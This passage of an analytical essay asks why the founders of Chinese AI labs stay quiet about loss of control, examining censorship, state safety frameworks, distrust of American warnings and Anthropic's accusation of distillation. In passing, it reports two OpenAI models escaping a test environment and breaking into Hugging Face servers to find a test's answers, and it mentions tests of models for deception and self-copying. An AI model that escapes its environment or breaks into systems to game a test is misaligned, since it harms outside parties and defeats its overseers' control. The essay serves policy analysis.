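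The timing also doesn't suggest that MiniMax went quiet because it went public. Yan said as little about loss of control in his keynote six months before the listing as in his podcast interview ten months after it. Money probably affects which dangers a company finds convenient to discuss, but investors alone can't explain the silence.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Three narrower explanations therefore remain plausible. The founders may expect AI to improve gradually and stay correctable, they may judge danger by comparison with the leading models, or they may avoid warnings that would make their open releases look reckless. All three could be true of the same founder, but they lead to different predictions.

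| What might happen | If they expect gradual, correctable AI | If they think as followers | If open releases discourage warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Kimi model overtakes every closed model | Little change | Moonshot says much more about danger | Little change, or less |
| MiniMax stops releasing its best weights | Little change | Little change | MiniMax says more about danger |
| Founders' private remarks become public | As calm as their public ones | Worried about American models more than their own | More worried than their public ones |
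| An AI seriously resists correction in a Chinese laboratory | Much more concern | More concern, since the danger is no longer only the leader's | Concern in private, less in public |

Private remarks would be the most useful evidence, because a founder who sees no danger and one who sees it but keeps quiet for business reasons may sound the same in public. An anonymous survey of researchers at the three companies would be easier to get than another leaked transcript. It could include questions about how likely they think it is that people will lose control of AI, whether their own company's models could be the cause, and whether they would feel free to say so.

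Moonshot plans to list in early 2027, so its prospectus may come sooner. A vague paragraph in it about harmful uses of AI would fit all three explanations. A promise to withhold the weights of any model that resisted correction, regardless of how rivals' models behaved, would be strong evidence against all three explanations, at least for Moonshot.

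## Explanations from politics and distrust of American warnings

The Chinese government restricts public speech, so founders may be afraid to raise catastrophic AI risk. They may also keep quiet because they regard the risk as the government's business, or because they distrust the American companies that issue many of the loudest warnings.

### Self-censorship

In late April 2026 a group of AI writers, researchers and podcasters, including Nathan Lambert, visited almost every major Chinese AI laboratory. Afra Wang, the only member of the group who had grown up in China, described the trip in *Mandate of AI* (2026). The founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all said publicly that they are building AGI, but when the visitors asked researchers about it, the researchers kept giving the same modest answer, "I want AI to replace myself." Wang called this "the wisdom of what not to say".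 In front of Westerners who might write down every word, the safest future to describe was one that suited the government's plans, in which AI is a useful tool that does the researcher's job.

This is an odd answer for someone avoiding the subject of danger, because AI that replaces AI researchers would be building better AI, which is what many safety researchers fear most. The researchers were probably avoiding grand claims about the future of society in general, including claims about catastrophic risk.

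They may also have been trying to make a good impression. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, another visitor wrote that foreign guests had a role in the companies' international marketing. A company that wants foreign customers has a commercial reason to sound modest and useful, even without pressure from censors.

Some people in Chinese AI worry about seeming to speak for the state. South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China's AI labs reveals* (2026) describes foreign guests at a Shanghai research institute asking about a wall map that showed chipmakers as mountains and AI ethics as twin peaks. A staff member reminded them more than once that the map was art and not an official statement.

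The authorities had not forbidden talk of AI catastrophe, since the state press printed a good deal of it in 2026. In February Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke to a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. In the excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he warned that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could be catastrophic. He doubted that training with human feedback, a common way to give models human values, would work on a superintelligence. He thought it better to slow down a bit than to risk an irreversible disaster. In July he told a forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction, and 观察者网, a Chinese news site, put the remark in its headline.

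People's Daily also interviewed Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance. In the translation by Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, he called loss of control the most concerning risk of AI. He said people must avoid a stage at which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers.

The most authoritative warning came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. The article, published under the byline Qing Yuan, described signs that the most advanced models were already slipping out of human constraints. It warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage 11 days later, so the editors evidently meant to publish it.

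According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese term *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and the article contains no call to slow down.

Not all Party publications take the danger so seriously. In June *Hongqi Wengao*, *Qiushi*'s sister journal, carried an essay by Yang Jianlei that attributed panic about machines replacing humans to ignorance of the technology. Yang warned that such misunderstandings could lead to strategic misjudgements. A founder who read both journals might conclude that either view was safe to express, or that it was safer to wait until the Party had settled its position.

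So companies can discuss the subject, but doing so could still be risky for a private company. Chinese founders know what happened to Jack Ma, who criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Ten days later the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing of Ant Group, the payments company he had founded. MiniMax is already listed in Hong Kong, and Moonshot and StepFun have both planned to follow, so all three have a listing or a planned listing to lose. But a founder who warned about loss of control would be agreeing with the regulators rather than attacking them as Ma did.

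If warning about AI carried a serious political risk, founders who did so should have been punished, or at least have waited until officials had spoken first. Yang Zhilin said in January 2026 that AGI could threaten humanity, ten months before the *Qiushi* article. There is no sign that the authorities punished Moonshot. In August, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, praised Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a member of the "China team" in AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, which are at least as important to the state as Moonshot, have also given warnings.

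Founders also had a politically safe way to raise the subject. In July two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to look for the test's answers. A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website treated this as proof that loss of control was a real risk, no longer science fiction, and blamed lax American attitudes to safety. A Chinese founder could have made the same argument and sounded patriotic. No such remark by Yang, Yan Junjie or Jiang Daxin has surfaced.

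Fear of censorship affects what people in the industry write. In his September essay on superhuman AI, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu cut a passage short because he was worried about getting it past the censors. The passage was about communism, according to Irene Zhang. Liu went on to discuss the dangers of AI at length, and the essay was still online five days later. State-owned media covered it sympathetically.

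Self-censorship more plausibly explains what founders say about their own products than what they say about AI in general. A general warning about AI repeats official policy, but a founder who said "our next model might escape our control" could draw scrutiny from the regulator. None of the three founders is known to have said anything like that, so nobody knows how the authorities would react.

### Safety as the government's job

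Wang attributes the researchers' modesty less to fear than to who defines the future. Wang argues that the industry does so in Silicon Valley, while in China the state does and companies build what it needs. Questions about jobs, inequality and the meaning of human life therefore belong to the government and the academics it supports. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, similarly describes Chinese AI leaders as people who build tools and don't advise Beijing on how society should change.

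The Chinese public doesn't press them to do otherwise. Lawfare cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

The government does require companies to test models before offering them to the public, as Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, discusses in Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, most of which concern what a model says, such as subversion, discrimination and insults. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger set, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

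A pass mark of 90% may be reasonable for offensive answers, which a company can correct one at a time, but it would be far too low for loss of control. An agent that ignored one in ten orders to stop would be dangerous to use at all. Also, because the rules cover services offered in China, they do little about people in other countries who download a Chinese model's weights.

The Chinese government discusses loss of control mainly in its AI safety governance framework, which sets out risks and principles but isn't a law. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw the first edition in September 2024. That edition said it couldn't rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. The second edition, a year later, added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of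 control a principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

A third edition came out in September 2026. It covers agents that act on their own, cyberattacks using the most advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). MiniMax advertises M4's skill at self-improvement, which the state lists as a risk.

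| Date | Official statement | What it covers | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Framework, first edition | AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control | Step 3, loss of control |
| September 2025 | Framework, second edition | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first | Step 3 |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on agents | Developers should be able to detect and block improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision | Nearest to step 3 |
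| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control" | Nearest to step 3 |
| September 2026 | Framework, third edition | Agents, cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement | At least step 2, misuse |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* article | AI with its own goals might threaten human survival | Step 3 |

None of these is known to include a threshold commitment, but most go further than anything MiniMax or StepFun has published. The Chinese state has been much more explicit about loss of control than either company.

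If founders left safety to the state, they would probably repeat its language when the subject came up, because that would be easy and safe. StepFun's chairman, Yin Qi, may have done so at the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke in July, when he called for ways to control agents' permissions and trace their actions. Regulators had issued their guidelines on agents two months earlier, and a week after the conference *Qiushi*'s website published a call for clear limits on what agents may decide and for records of their behaviour. Yin's remarks are the closest StepFun has come to a warning, but he may have been following official policy.

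The idea that companies leave safety to the state explains Moonshot's behavior less well, because Moonshot acted before the rules were final. A week after the government proposed export limits on AI hacking tools, Moonshot announced that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Filtering the training data and testing the result must have taken longer than a week, so the work must have begun before the proposal, though Moonshot may have seen the rules coming. The company also wrote its own release policy.

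The state also treats safety as partly the companies' job. The July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website asked leading AI companies to proceed prudently and fit their models with guardrails. Xue Lan told People's Daily that society can't accept being pushed along by the companies that build large models. That is a good reason for the government to set limits, but officials need to know what the models can do to set sensible ones, and developers usually find that out first.

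Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment said in September that Beijing had shifted its regulatory attention this year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. The Asia Society found regulators still concentrating on content in July, so the change is probably at an early stage. Wang also cautioned that neither the Chinese nor the American government appeared prepared for a real loss-of-control incident, so founders who leave the problem to the state may be relying on officials who aren't ready to deal with it.

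Leaving safety to the state could also mean that companies report dangerous abilities to regulators but not to the public. In that case, one could infer almost nothing from their silence about whether they test for them. But there is no public evidence that the three companies file such reports.

### How China received the September calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would take similar steps. The same day 第一财经's *Anthropic联合创始人兼首席执行官：必须放慢提升AI模型能力的速度* (2026) summarized the essay briefly and neutrally for Chinese readers. According to the summary, Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align and protect their models and to let outside evaluators check the results,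 not to stop training models.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also used the essay to ask the American government not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling. He warned that Americans and everyone else would be in grave danger if China took the lead, according to *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026).

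China's foreign ministry responded within two days, warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, experts told Qi (2026) that the Americans who wanted a slowdown and those who opposed one both aimed to contain China. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) accused the executives of trying to keep their market dominance. It pointed out that their companies were still buying computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

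That last point is weaker than it looks. A company that thinks everyone should slow down together may keep going until the others agree, because stopping alone would only make it fall behind. But Chinese companies had good reason to object to the plan as a whole. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is six months behind an American one. If both work half as fast, the Chinese laboratory needs a year to get where its rival is now. So an equal slowdown would double its delay, even before chip controls widened the gap.

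Liu Shengyu's essay appeared the day after Amodei's. Liu wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI to everyone cheaply. He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but reports that readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported the essay. Some readers called Amodei's talk of major risks alarmist, and others called Anthropic "techno-fascist".

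Zhang thinks many Chinese readers underestimate how sincere American AI leaders can be. She once told a Chinese acquaintance who works around AI that Amodei favours export controls on China because he believes democracies should lead in such a powerful technology. The acquaintance found this too simple to be true and asked if that was all. She says political analysts in Beijing look for a commercial motive or a coordinated plot against China. Chinese engineers used to think they shared their American colleagues' hopes and are now angry to learn that some of those colleagues think they are fighting a new Cold War.

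It is reasonable to discount a warning you can't check if the person giving it would profit from being believed, although that motive doesn't make the warning false. But Chinese founders can check much of Anthropic's warning without trusting the company. Concordia AI in Beijing has reported a sharp rise in the risks from advanced models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested Chinese models for deception and self-copying.

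The reception of Zeng Yi's interview suggests that it matters a great deal who gives the warning. In February, Zeng also argued for slowing down, in an interview with a commentator from the Party's main newspaper, and China Daily published it. In September, the foreign ministry called much the same idea fearmongering when it came from an American. The comparison isn't perfect, because Zeng was talking about superintelligence and didn't ask anyone to deny China chips.

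The record doesn't support the idea that distrust kept founders quiet. If it had, they should have been more open before relations soured, but Yang avoided the subject of danger in 2024 and Yan did in July 2025, both long before Amodei's essay. The companies with the most reason to resent the United States should also be the quietest. Yet Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned in November 2026 that self-improvement could create new risks for human oversight, after the United States had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025. The *Qiushi* article warned about human survival and also attacked countries that restrict technology exports, so its author saw no contradiction between fearing AI and resenting American policy.

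Distrust better explains which dangers people discuss. Someone who thinks American companies want to dominate AI will naturally worry about monopoly, as Liu and Yan both do. Yan may simply believe in open models, but warning about monopoly also lets him discuss the dangers of AI without agreeing with Anthropic.

Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun are not known to have responded to the September calls. A news search for Moonshot's reaction found only statements by the government and the state press. There was no separate search for reactions from MiniMax or StepFun, so the evidence about them is weaker. Moonshot's announcement about K3.1 Pro came six weeks after Amodei's essay and addressed a danger he also had in mind, but it isn't known to have mentioned him.

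### The distillation accusation

Moonshot and MiniMax have a more direct reason to distrust the American company Anthropic. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused them and DeepSeek of using its model Claude to train their own models, a practice called distillation. It did not name StepFun. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the three companies exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers to get around this.

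| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, use of computers, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies |

Anthropic traced the Moonshot accounts partly through data that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

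The number of exchanges doesn't prove distillation by itself. MiniMax had 385 employees when it listed in January, so 13 million exchanges come to about 34,000 each, or roughly 90 a day over a year. A programmer working with coding agents could easily reach that. Wang found that every researcher the group met in China liked Claude and used a workaround to access it. Programmers also tend to switch quickly to a better model. Anthropic's stronger evidence is that the accounts sent huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few abilities, which isn't how people normally use a chatbot. Anthropic published an example that resembles those prompts, but not the data an outsider would need to check the claim.

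Other American companies have made similar complaints. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions to collect its models' answers. Fortune (2026) covered Anthropic's accusation at the time, but there is no known reply from Moonshot or MiniMax. China's government has called American accusations of AI theft "groundless".

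Anthropic presented distillation as a safety problem, arguing that models distilled from Claude are unlikely to keep its safeguards and that the danger grows if a company releases the weights. This is plausible, because a developer that collects only Claude's answers to coding questions will get few examples of Claude refusing to help a criminal. The weak safeguards that British and American tests found in Kimi K3 fit the argument but don't confirm it, since Moonshot could simply have put little work into them.

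In the same post, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting China's access to chips. Such arguments give Chinese companies a reason not to publish bad news about their models. If Moonshot reported that a new Kimi model had tried to escape its operators, Americans could use the report to argue for tighter export controls. Export controls and trade blacklists were already the main complaint the Asia Society's contacts raised in July.

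That incentive may exist, but it doesn't fit the differences between the three companies. Anthropic accused Moonshot, which has published the most about the dangers of its models, but not StepFun, which has published the least. Resentment over the accusation would produce the opposite pattern, though with only three companies this one could be chance.

Diplomacy may provide a better test. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's account gives little detail. If the two governments publish an agreement that mentions loss of control, a Chinese founder could support it without seeming to side with Anthropic or taking a position before the Party does. Founders who had kept quiet out of caution or distrust should then start to speak. If founders still say nothing, their reasons probably have more to do with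 their beliefs or their products.
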